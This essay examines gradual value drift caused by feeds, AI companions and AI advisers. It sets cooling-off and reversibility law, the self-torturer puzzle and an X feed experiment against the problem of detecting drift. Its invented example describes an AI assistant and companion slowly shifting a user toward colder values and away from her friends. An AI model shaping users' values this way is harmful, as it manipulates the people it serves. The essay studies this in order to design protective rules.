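# Gradual value change through AI systems with no moment of decision, and how delay and reversal rules could apply to it

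## What cooling-off and reversibility rules assume, and what gradual change lacks

A cooling-off rule is a law that delays a choice or lets a person undo it within a fixed time. Someone who signs a contract on her own doorstep, for example, can often cancel it within a few days. A reversibility requirement is stricter and allows a change only if the earlier state can be restored. Both suit decision points, which are identifiable moments when a person chooses between options. Some software now influences people without any such moment. Examples are recommender systems, which select the posts and videos in a social media feed; AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for an ongoing social or emotional relationship; and AI advisers, which are assistants that people consult about personal, moral or practical decisions. Any of them could shift a person's values slightly, many times over.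 The result would be value drift, a change in what a person cares about or judges right that builds up through small steps, without a choice to change.

An invented but ordinary user, a nurse named Hanna, shows the difficulty. In January she opens an account on a video app, starts chatting to an AI companion after late shifts, and begins regularly asking an assistant about money and family. She tends to watch clips about benefit cheats to the end, so the app shows her a few more each month. The companion is always free to talk, and by summer she finds her friends hard work. Her brother borrows money, and each time she asks about him, the assistant's advice slightly favours looking after herself first. By December she thinks it sensible to believe that people in trouble mostly deserve it and that she owes her brother nothing, though she would have called those views cold in January.

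The only obvious days to start a waiting period were the days she opened the three accounts, but on those days her values had not changed at all.

### Two rules for people who have signed something

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued its Cooling-Off Rule in 1972 to deal with unfair and deceptive selling away from the seller's premises. Besides door-to-door sales, the rule covers sales in hotel rooms, fairgrounds, workplaces and dormitory lounges.

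Under the current text in the government's online code of regulations, eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, the sale starts a cancellation period that ends at midnight of the third business day afterward. The seller must write the transaction date and the cancellation deadline on a form, give the buyer two copies and explain the right to cancel aloud. The seller may still deliver and take payment during those three days, so the rule doesn't delay the transaction. If the buyer does nothing, the sale stands. If she cancels in writing, the seller has ten business days to refund every payment, return anything she traded in and end any claim on her property that secured the debt. She must make the goods available in substantially the condition in which she received them.

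The seller may not pass the buyer's debt to a finance company before midnight of the fifth business day. A third party holding the debt would make the sale much harder to reverse, so the rule bars the transfer until slightly after the buyer's right to cancel expires.

The EU's version, *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from contracts made at a distance (such as online or by telephone) or away from business premises. The period starts on the day the parties conclude the contract for services, and on the day the consumer takes possession for goods. If the trader never mentions the right, the period runs for a further 12 months; if the trader mentions it late, the consumer gets 14 days from then. If the consumer does nothing, the contract again stays in force. Withdrawal ends both sides'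 obligations under the contract. The trader repays the price and the standard delivery cost within 14 days, and the consumer returns the goods and pays for any loss of value caused by handling beyond ordinary inspection.

The right has recently become easier to use. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell through websites or apps must display a prominent withdrawal button, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. Before that, consumers often had to search for forms or draft emails, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*.

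If Hanna lives in the EU, she may well have had this right without knowing it. The directive also covers digital services that people pay for with personal data, provided the trader uses the data for more than running the service or meeting legal duties, and a free feed that sells targeted advertising probably qualifies. So European law does have an answer to the question about the day. Her clock started when she opened the account in January, and it ran out two weeks later. (EU consumer law has a wider concept, the "transactional decision", but the right to withdraw hangs on the contract.)

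The directive applies the same logic to regular deliveries. When a consumer signs up for a series of goods, her 14-day cooling-off period starts when the first item arrives. That is reasonable for coffee beans, because the tenth bag will be much like the first. But a feed that adjusts to its user keeps changing, so her first two weeks with it are poor evidence of what it will be like months later.

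The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2011) covered purchases of $25 or more "whether under single or multiple contracts", which stops a seller from staying under the threshold by splitting a large order into small ones. But this works by adding up the prices of contracts that each have a date and a signature, and Hanna's year has nothing comparable to add up.

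### Undoing a change takes a record of what came before

A reversibility requirement needs everything a cooling-off rule needs: an event to attach to, a period, a default, and a rule for what each side gives back. It also needs a record of the earlier state, without which nobody can tell whether a reversal has succeeded. For a sale, that record takes little effort to obtain, because the receipt shows the price and date, and the condition of a product such as a vacuum cleaner on delivery is easy to establish.

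Nobody recorded what Hanna cared about in January. The platform's logs show what held her attention, but people watch plenty of things they disapprove of. The best source on her earlier values is Hanna herself in December, but she looks back on them with the values she has by then.

If she had withdrawn from the video app in time, the directive would have ended the contract, let the company close her account and entitled her to a copy of most of what she had uploaded. These remedies cover only her legal position and her files, which would have been enough in January, when there was nothing else to restore.

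The directive makes exceptions to the right to withdraw for sealed hygiene goods once they have been opened, goods that have become inseparably mixed with other items after delivery, and services that the trader has fully performed. In these cases going back is impossible or makes little sense, so the law drops the right and lets the sale stand. Values a person has absorbed over a year look much like the mixed goods, but a reversibility requirement would block a change that could not be undone.

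For downloads and paid services, the directive requires the trader to obtain the consumer's express consent to start early, and her acknowledgement that she will lose the right to withdraw, before that right lapses. This gives her a second decision just before the purchase becomes irreversible. The rule works because the trader knows in advance when that will happen, whereas nobody knows in advance when a gradual change in values will become irreversible.

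### Opting, converting and drifting

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Opting* (1984–85), which she later reworked as *Big Decisions* (2006), explains what makes a personal decision "big" and how people reach the same result without making one. In her view, the theory of rational choice fits middle-sized decisions, in which a person weighs options by what she believes and wants, but it fits very small and very big decisions badly. A person choosing among identical sweets has no reason to prefer one and simply picks. A big decision changes the beliefs and wants that the person would use to make it.

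She calls such a decision opting. It changes the core of a person's beliefs and values, and it is impossible or prohibitively hard to reverse. The person makes it knowingly, believing both that they have a genuine choice between live alternatives and that the choice will change them irrevocably. Afterward, they may go on measuring their life against the option they rejected. One example is Edward VIII giving up the throne to marry.

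In a case of converting, a person knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled and does not believe she has a choice. Afterwards she typically regards her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy's move to live among the peasants was a case of converting.

A person drifts when she knows that she is making decisions but does not see that any of them is big. She takes a series of small steps, and only in retrospect can anyone see that together they determined the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit draws on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it, and who cited a study that found the same pattern in the careers of lawbreakers. She adds drug addiction as another example. A drifter and an opter may end up in what looks like the same place. A cooling-off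 rule could help the opter because she has a particular day on which to stop and think, whereas the drifter's decisions are spread over hundreds of days, none of which looks important.

Hanna is even further from opting than Ullmann-Margalit's drifter, who at least makes decisions and knows it. Letting the next video play is barely a decision. Ullmann-Margalit also thought that an informed spectator can sometimes see how big a step a drifter is taking, and that the drifter may then be deceiving herself. In Hanna's case, the best-informed spectator is probably the company that holds the logs, so it seems a little unfair to accuse her of self-deception.

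Ullmann-Margalit thinks that breaking a leap into reversible steps is a reasonable way to approach a choice too big for ordinary reasoning. A person unsure about marrying can live with her partner first, and someone offered a post abroad can try a term there, then a year. Drift is also a sequence of small steps, which makes it awkward to object to drift just for being gradual. But unlike someone who drifts, the person trying out the post knows what the steps add up to, can still turn back, and has a date on which she must say yes or no.

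It is less clear whether going back from a core change makes sense. Ullmann-Margalit allows that most acts are reversible in the everyday sense that an apology or a repayment can restore something close enough to the earlier situation. But she argues that once the person herself has changed, going back on the decision may be meaningless. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”*, an essay from Oxford University Press, which published her collected papers, explains this through her term "rationality base", meaning the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons. A big decision replaces these, and the person then judges the change by her new beliefs and desires.

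Yemima Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one’s mind*, thinks this is too pessimistic. She argues that a person's values, unlike the axioms of geometry, can be criticized from within. People give up communism or life on a kibbutz because they see where their ideals have led and dislike it. That seems right, and it means people need not be stuck with values they drifted into. But her examples depend on someone noticing a result and disliking it, whereas Hanna has noticed that she sees less of her friends and does not mind.

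Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that cases like Ullmann-Margalit's create any special difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice. If she is right, a person facing a big decision is better equipped than Ullmann-Margalit feared, but that does little for a person who never faces such a decision.

### What counts as value drift

Ullmann-Margalit's "core" takes in beliefs as well as values. Value drift is narrower, and three neighbouring kinds of change fall outside it.

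Changes in taste and habit are different from changes in values. If Hanna stops liking jazz, she has not changed her view of how anyone ought to live or what people owe each other. A habit can persist against her values, since she may open an app every morning and wish she didn't. It becomes evidence of value drift only when she starts to defend it.

Changes in factual belief are harder to separate from changes in values. Suppose the feed has convinced her that most benefit claims are fraudulent. Her hostility to claimants may then come from applying values she has always held to a false statistic. One rough test is to correct the statistic and see whether the hostility goes away. If it stays, something other than her information has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* similarly distinguishes experiences that teach people something from experiences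 that change their preferences and plans, and notes that falling in love tends to do both. Real cases will often be mixed, and any measurement of drift has to allow for that. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is still an open empirical question how much deep personal change is gradual and how much is sudden.

Much gradual value change is good. People become more patient, or lose a prejudice after years of working beside those they were prejudiced against, and nobody thinks these changes should have required formal consent. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the everyday examples of people lukewarm about having children who come to value their child above almost everything, and emigrants whose values move towards those of their new country. A rule that paused every such change would hold people to whatever they believed when they opened an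 account, so a useful rule has to distinguish the changes that deserve a pause from those that don't.

The person's own judgment will not settle that. *Big Decisions* has a story about a man who put off having children because fatherhood had made his friends boring. When he had a child, he became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy and approved of the man he had become. According to another essay from Oxford University Press, one can side with the values held before the change, side with those held after it, or look for a compromise, though its terms are hard to specify. The father at least had a moment when he could weigh the decision. By the time Hanna approves in December, the process has already changed her, and her approval would sound the same whether the process had been good or bad for her.

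### Four questions for any rule

In the two sales rules, the contract provides the trigger. Drift involves no signature, so a rule that protects people from it needs another trigger, such as a date, an amount of use or a measured change. The rule also has to respond to the total change, because each step, judged separately, may not seem worth stopping. Philosophers call this difficulty the puzzle of the self-torturer.

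The rule needs a baseline to compare the person with. In a sale, the receipt provides one. For values, someone must record the person's earlier state in advance or find similar people whom the system has not affected. The rule must also specify what delay or stop it imposes and what happens if the person ignores it. Under both sales rules, the contract stands if the buyer does nothing. If the same default applied to drift, the influence would continue, and a person who likes what she has become would have little reason to interrupt it.

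The last question is whether anyone can restore the earlier state. It may be possible to return Hanna's feed to its January settings, and she can ring her friends, but neither would necessarily bring back what she used to think of them.

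## Why a rule that checks each step never fires: the puzzle of the self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. At the start of each week he may try out any settings he likes. The dial then goes back to where it was, and he can either leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back down.

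In the first week, setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and pays $10,000, so the self-torturer advances. The same reasoning applies at every later setting. If he follows it for 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, he will have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, and he would gladly return all the money to get back to 0. He knows this from the start, because he could try the highest settings in the first week.

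The standard theory of rational choice requires preferences to be transitive, so someone who prefers setting 2 to 1, and 1 to 0, must also prefer 2 to 0. The self-torturer prefers every setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, his preferences form a loop, so he cannot rank the settings from best to worst. Under the theory, he is irrational. But most people would take a lot of money for a change they can't feel, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony. Quinn thought we resemble the self-torturer in everyday matters such as eating, where one more bite gives us pleasure and makes no difference to our figure, but a great many bites do.

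Hanna's year on the video app is much like the self-torturer's case. Each evening gives her some entertainment or company and changes her values by an amount she cannot notice. A regulator examining any single week for a harmful change would find nothing worth stopping.

### Choosing the stopping point in advance

Quinn argues that the self-torturer should pick an acceptable stopping point and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. This conflicts with the usual view that a rational person never passes up an available option he prefers, all things considered. Quinn accepted this conflict and wrote that rational choice has a "quasi-deontological" side, meaning roughly that a plan can bind the person who made it somewhat as a duty would.

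Any particular stopping point is arbitrary. Suppose the man plans to stop at setting 25. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that he should keep to the plan because, if he abandons it, he has little reason to expect that he will keep to any later one. He would then continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that he might stop at 26 instead. He would have more money and no noticeable increase in pain, so it is hard to see what he would have done wrong. They add that a rational person has good reason to expect to stop before the last setting, since it is plainly unacceptable.

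That seems fair for a fully rational person who knows which setting he is on. But a protective rule is for people who may not be keeping count, and for them Bratman's pessimism is the safer assumption. The arbitrariness is also less of a problem for a rule than for a theory of rationality. The EU's 14-day withdrawal period for purchases works well enough, even though the exact cutoff is arbitrary.

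### Does each step really make no difference?

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, claim to show where Quinn's argument goes wrong. In their solution, as Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, the man spends his trial period visiting the settings many times in different orders and describing each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then receives a table of how often he used each description at each setting. He might have said "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. The lowest and highest settings obviously get different descriptions, so the percentages must change somewhere in between. He therefore has evidence that some single steps increase his expected pain, and at some point an extra $10,000 will no longer be worth the extra pain.

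Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. They call the self-torturer Alice. If she feels nothing at 0, and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then she feels nothing at 1,000 either. This argument doesn't require her to discriminate perfectly. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts is crude, but if someone raises the voltage in tiny steps, one step will still change the reading from 0 to 1. They do allow that two neighbouring settings may seem identical when Alice compares only those two, perhaps because her memory of one blends into her experience of the other.

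For value drift, this suggests that a change too small for Hanna to feel may still show up if someone measures her values often enough. But detecting the steps would not be sufficient. In Erik Carlson's version of the puzzle, some steps do hurt slightly more, but Alice still thinks $10,000 is worth a very slight increase in pain, and the increases together still ruin her.

Voorhoeve and Binmore explain the self-torturer's mistake with a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky studied. When people compare two options, they often ignore any quality on which the options are nearly equal and decide on the others. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience. The first gets 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, the second gets 3 and 4, and the third gets 4 and 2. The employer ignores one-point gaps in intelligence, so she prefers the first applicant to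 the second and the second to the third, both times on experience. But the first and third are two points apart in intelligence, which she considers more important, so she prefers the third to the first. Tversky got experimental subjects to choose in circles like this, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake.

The shortcut saves effort and usually does no harm, but it misleads Alice because at every step she ignores the pain and compares only the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore propose that she compare each setting with a fixed baseline, usually setting 0. Alice works out how much money she would need at setting 0 to be as well off as she would be at setting 11, with its $110,000 and slight chance of discomfort. This might be $60,000. For setting 749, where she would have $7.49 million and be in great pain, she might pay up to $50,000 to stay at 0. Once she has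 valued every setting this way, she can rank them all without a loop. The method works poorly for settings very close to the baseline, where she may be tempted to use the shortcut again, so they recommend comparing those settings with a more distant one.

### A bad series without a bad step

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that solving the puzzle requires finding a step that was not worth taking. Their example is a smoker who would like the next cigarette but does not want to die of lung cancer. If each cigarette does a little cumulative damage, Arntzenius and McCarthy's approach may work, since the smoker can look for the point where the damage outweighs the pleasure. Suppose instead that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a dangerous mutation. Every cigarette then offers the same trade. On the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should either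 never smoke or never stop, yet smoking a few and then quitting seems perfectly reasonable.

Tenenbaum and Raffman start their own account from what they call vague projects, which have no precise point of completion and do not depend on any one action. Someone writing a book has to spend many afternoons on it, but she could skip any one of them and still finish. If she skips every afternoon on which she would rather read the newspaper, she will not finish it. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of activity can be irrational even if no single action in it is. They distinguish the punctate perspective, which covers the actions available at one moment, from the extended perspective, which covers the whole period. The extended perspective requires her to do enough writing overall, and it permits her to write on a given afternoon even if she would rather not.

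The self-torturer has two such projects, making a decent amount of money and living relatively free of pain. He may therefore stop at a setting even though the next one, considered alone, looks better. He acts rationally if he ends up with an acceptable amount of both.

In another example, Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he should accept, since no more injections will follow. The self-torturer may refuse a practically identical trade because it belongs to a long series. If that is right, an inspector who sees only the trade cannot tell whether it is a good one. The same goes for values. A novel that shifts Hanna's views by a tiny amount would hardly justify a pause, but a feed that does so every week for a year might.

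Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the standard theory can handle all this. He considers the puzzle a version of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Most philosophers conclude that the claim about single grains must be false somewhere, though we may be unable to say where, or there may be no definite answer. Elson thinks the same is true of the claim that one more turn of the dial is always worth the money.

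Elson first sets out a version with exact numbers. Each setting adds 5 units of well-being through money, while the pain at a setting subtracts about 1.333 raised to the power of that setting, so the pain starts small and grows quickly. The man's total well-being peaks at setting 10, and from setting 16 onwards he is worse off than when he started. Nobody could give such precise figures for real preferences, so instead of a single peak there is a zone of settings that are each arguably the best. Elson says the man should stop somewhere in that zone, because stopping earlier or later would definitely be worse than stopping at some setting inside it.

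Elson also contrasts the self-torturer with a shepherd who needs enough stones by nightfall to build a cairn. If the shepherd starts too late to gather enough, he may as well not bother, since half a cairn is no use to him. A self-torturer who has gone too far still has good reason to stop, because the next setting will be worse. Value drift seems closer to the self-torturer's case, so a rule that fires late may still do some good.

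Elson admits that he has not solved the original version, in which the steps are truly imperceptible. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to justify refusing $10,000 to avoid an increase that nobody can feel. But his disagreement with Tenenbaum and Raffman matters less to someone writing a rule than to a theorist, because even if one step were decisive, nobody could identify it by examining the steps one at a time.

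Chrisoula Andreou offers another way out in a 2023 book. She argues that rational people are accountable to their appraisals of outcomes as acceptable or unacceptable, as well as to their preferences between options. Some settings in the loop can therefore be acceptable and others not, even though every setting is less preferred than some other. Duncan MacIntosh had pointed out that the idea of an unacceptable situation needs further explanation, and *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) is one response to Andreou's book. A rule for value drift needs a similar judgment about the total, because a measurement can show how far someone's values have moved but someone has to decide how much movement is acceptable.

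### Step, baseline and window rules

Suppose a questionnaire gives each user a weekly score, v, for some value, such as how far people in trouble deserve help. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in the population. A protective rule could use the score in at least three ways:

- A step rule fires if v has moved more than a set amount since last week.
- A baseline rule fires if v has moved more than a set amount since the start.
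- A window rule fires if v has moved more than a set amount within a fixed period, such as the last 13 weeks.

In an invented example, Hanna's score moves by 0.02 SD a week, always in the same direction. After 52 weeks it has moved 1.04 SD, enough to take someone from the middle of the population past about 85% of the others.

| Rule | Threshold | Largest movement it covers in the year | When it fires |
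|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.1 SD since last week | 0.02 SD | Never |
| Baseline, fixed in January | 0.5 SD since the start | 1.04 SD | Week 26 |
| Baseline, reset every 13 weeks | 0.5 SD since the last reset | 0.26 SD | Never |
| Window | 0.2 SD within 13 weeks | 0.26 SD | Week 11 |

The step rule would also miss much faster drift. Someone could move by exactly 0.1 SD every week, or 5.2 SD in a year, without triggering it. Lowering the threshold below 0.02 would flag Hanna, but it would also flag anyone who had read a moving novel or had a bad week at work.

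Real questionnaires also have measurement error. If each weekly score has an independent, normally distributed error of 0.2 SD, the measured change since last week will exceed 0.1 SD about 72% of the time, and the figure is practically the same for someone who isn't drifting. A step rule at this threshold would therefore fire most weeks, almost regardless of drift. The baseline rule is more reliable because drift adds up over the months and random error does not. If the regulator averages four weekly scores at the start and four later on, error alone will produce a gap of more than 0.5 SD in only about 1 comparison in 2,500.

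A step rule is still useful for sudden changes. If a redesigned feed moved Hanna's score by 0.3 SD in a week, the step rule would fire at once, while the baseline rule might not fire for months.

The window rule limits how fast values can drift, so in the example it fires before the baseline rule only because Hanna is drifting fast enough. At 0.015 SD a week she would move 0.195 SD in any 13 weeks, just under the limit, and the window rule would never fire. Over a year she would move 0.78 SD, and the baseline rule would fire in week 34. Lawmakers face a similar choice about how to add up small acts when they write laws on takeovers and coercive control.

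The baseline rule also catches ordinary changes. Over ten years, many users will move more than 0.5 SD on at least one measure for reasons unrelated to the app. A company could reasonably object that a comparison with a user's values from a decade ago is weak evidence of its product's effect, and ask to update the baseline periodically.

Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant of the puzzle in which the self-torturer has amnesia. Each week he has forgotten the earlier steps, believes that an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems sensible to take the money each time, but he ends up in the same agony. A rule that resets its baseline every quarter puts the regulator in his position. Each quarter the regulator finds that Hanna's score has moved 0.26 SD, well below the threshold, and makes her new score the baseline. After four quarters her score has moved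 1.04 SD, and no one has had any reason to act.

This could happen without bad intent. A company might ask everyone to retake the questionnaire after an app update and treat the new answers as the starting point, or a user might lose her old scores when she opens a new account. A simple precaution is to keep the original score and compare later scores with it, even if a more recent baseline is also in use. Resetting the baseline is easier to defend when somebody has looked at the whole change since the start and judged it acceptable.

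### The self-torturer's preferences stay the same

The self-torturer differs from Hanna in an important way, because his preferences do not change. The encyclopedia's entry treats them as "stable but intransitive", and it sets aside people who have no lasting concerns to answer to after some transformation. He hates pain as much at setting 1,000 as he did at 0. He can also turn the dial back to 0 during his weekly trial and feel what he has given up. If he goes too far, he will know it and want to return.

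Value drift also changes the person who judges the total. Hanna cannot briefly return to her January values to see whether she prefers them, and in December she has no wish to go back. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that Alice check her ranking by working it out again from setting 1,000, and they expect her, after some revision, to reach the same ranking from either end. Hanna might well reach different rankings, because in January she would have paid to avoid becoming the person she is in December, and by December she might pay to stay that way. She could accept the figure of 1.04 SD on both dates and still judge differently on each whether anything had gone wrong.

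## X's feed algorithm: switching it off did not undo the change

Hanna's scores are invented, but a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, measured how far a real feed moved people's opinions and what happened when people left it. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm to select and order posts, including many from accounts the user did not follow. The "Following" tab showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment without X's involvement and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They switched the algorithm on for some people who had been using the "Following" feed, and off for some who had been using "For you".

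### Four groups over seven weeks

The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and offered $2.50 for staying on it and completing a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 people completed that survey.

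Compliance with the assigned feed was 89%, as measured by a browser extension that some participants installed, and 85% of the full sample reported keeping to their feed always or most of the time. The main results include people who did not keep to their assigned feed, so they probably understate the effect a little.

The design produced four groups. The table's first column of figures shows the average score for how much people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The other two columns show shares of people.

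| Group | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Negative view of Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Switched to algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Stayed on algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Switched to chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the priorities score by 4.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 0.7 to 8.7. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These intervals are wide. With so many survey questions, a few answers might also have shifted by chance, so the researchers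 combined everything on policy and current news into one index. That index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21).

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index moved by 0.02 SD, if anything further in the conservative direction. A small sample is unlikely to explain this null result, since this half of the experiment had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the other half. An interval calculated from the published P value runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which is consistent with a slight reversal but not with one of 0.12 SD. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, the published figures imply that a mismatch this large between the two effects would arise in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

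The three groups that had used the algorithm gave similar answers, while the group that stayed off it answered differently. After seven weeks, the people who switched it on had roughly caught up with those who were using it before the experiment began. If the two starting populations were otherwise alike, this looks more like a shift that happens within weeks and then levels off than like Hanna's steady 0.02 SD a week. A shift of 0.12 SD would never trigger a baseline rule with a threshold of 0.5 SD. That figure is also an average over hundreds of people, which the researchers could detect only because they had a randomly chosen comparison group, and which no single participant's questionnaire could have revealed.

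The researchers inferred persistence from long-standing users of the algorithm, who kept their opinions when they left it. They did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone. Nature Asia's press summary says the study found that the effects "endure even after algorithmic curation is removed", which is a stronger claim than the design can support.

### The people who had already opted out

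The main doubt about the asymmetry is whether the two starting populations were alike. The algorithmic feed was the default, so everyone who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. These 1,206 users, in groups of 626 and 580, were slightly older than those who started on the algorithmic feed, more often had a college degree (63% against 56%) and more often used X for hard news (73% against 68%).

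Because users were randomly assigned within each starting group, the result for switching on is sound for people like those 1,206, and the result for switching off is sound for people like the other 3,759. But random assignment does not make the two groups comparable with each other, so differences between the people in them could explain why the results differ. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other's age, education and other recorded characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not reweight for traits they had not measured. One example they give is a desire for control, which might lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also to react differently when its contents change.

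Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four academics, who all praised the method. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo raised the same problem of unmeasured traits. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid pointed out that the participants already used X regularly, so the results do not show how the algorithm affects new users. She added that no one knows whether the effect fades or grows over a longer period.

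The paper attributes lasting effects to "initial exposure", but many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably tried the default algorithmic feed before leaving it. For them the experiment was a second exposure. If a first exposure has a permanent effect, some of them would already have been affected before the experiment began, and the measured effect would be smaller than the true one.

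The study also covers only one platform in one summer, more than six months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X can change its algorithm at any time, and the researchers might not have noticed a change during the seven weeks. More recent work suggests that the feed has kept some of its political slant. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the two tabs and found that the algorithmic one showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content. A study of 715 American users, described in 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), found that the algorithm promotes posts that provoke anger, more noticeably for Democrats. Both support the finding about what the feed contains, but neither tests whether the feed still changes users' views.

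Theo Serlin of King's College London told Straight Arrow News, in *Social media like X changes your politics*, that people who were using Twitter before Musk bought it have since become more conservative relative to people who weren't. His evidence does not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

### Changed opinions and unchanged loyalties

Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. On a measure combining the two, switching the algorithm on had an effect of −0.004 SD, which is practically zero. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than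 several weeks to change.

That may be right, but experiments can also change feelings about the other party. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* describes a 2025 study in which researchers re-ranked X feeds to show fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants' feelings towards their opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale. That study targeted posts for their hostility, whereas the X experiment compared the platform's two ordinary feeds.

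It is hard to say how much of the measured change counts as value drift. The change in policy priorities comes closest, since priorities concern what a person cares about. But someone may move crime up her list because she believes there is more of it, and the survey did not correct people's factual beliefs and ask again to rule this out. The experiment therefore shows changed opinions and priorities but does not establish a change in deep values.

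The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, although the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% to 9.3%. The sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably. If the pattern is real, though, the feed mostly moved people in a direction they were already open to, and they would have had little reason to object.

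### How the follows outlast the algorithm

The proposed mechanism starts with which posts the algorithm selects. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts from each of a participant's two tabs, so researchers could compare both feeds for the same person. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organizations supplied 26.7% of the chronological posts but only 11.3% of the algorithmic ones, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts barely changed, from 32.0% to 33.0%. The feed that moved people to the right therefore still contained about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

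Some users then follow the accounts the algorithm shows them. The researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the second survey. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who left it off. The largest difference, 0.18 standard deviations, was in follows of conservative activists. Follows of liberal accounts and news outlets did not change significantly.

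The follow list then determines what the chronological tab shows. The extension recorded that tab even for people who were using the algorithmic one, so the researchers could see what each person would have found on going back. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological tab was 9 percentage points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than for people who had never switched. The estimate relies on the few hundred people who ran the extension at the end. The tabs showed no such difference before the experiment. Anyone who clicked "Following" after the seven weeks would have returned to the old setting but seen different posts.

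People who left the algorithm kept following much the same accounts as those who stayed, which fits this explanation. The follow lists of long-standing users fit it less well. Among people who stayed on the algorithmic feed throughout, 12.5% followed a political activist, compared with 12.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If follows explained the whole effect, one would expect a larger gap after months or years of recommendations. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in other ways, but it suggests that follows explain only part of the persistence. Gauthier and colleagues claim only that follows help to explain it.

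Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, another academic in the Science Media Centre Spain collection, thinks the political effect is a by-product of an algorithm that promotes whatever holds attention. In his view, that content happened to be more conservative in this setting, and users then adapted whom they followed. If he is right, a rule that applied only to intentional persuasion would not cover this effect.

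### Why the Facebook and Instagram study found nothing

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm was a study by Guess and colleagues (2023), who worked with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. The Meta studies covered September to December 2020, during and just after the US presidential election, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. The researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users and left it in place for others. Users with the chronological feed used the platforms less, and Reason magazine reported that they saw more political content and more potential misinformation, but fewer posts with uncivil language. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

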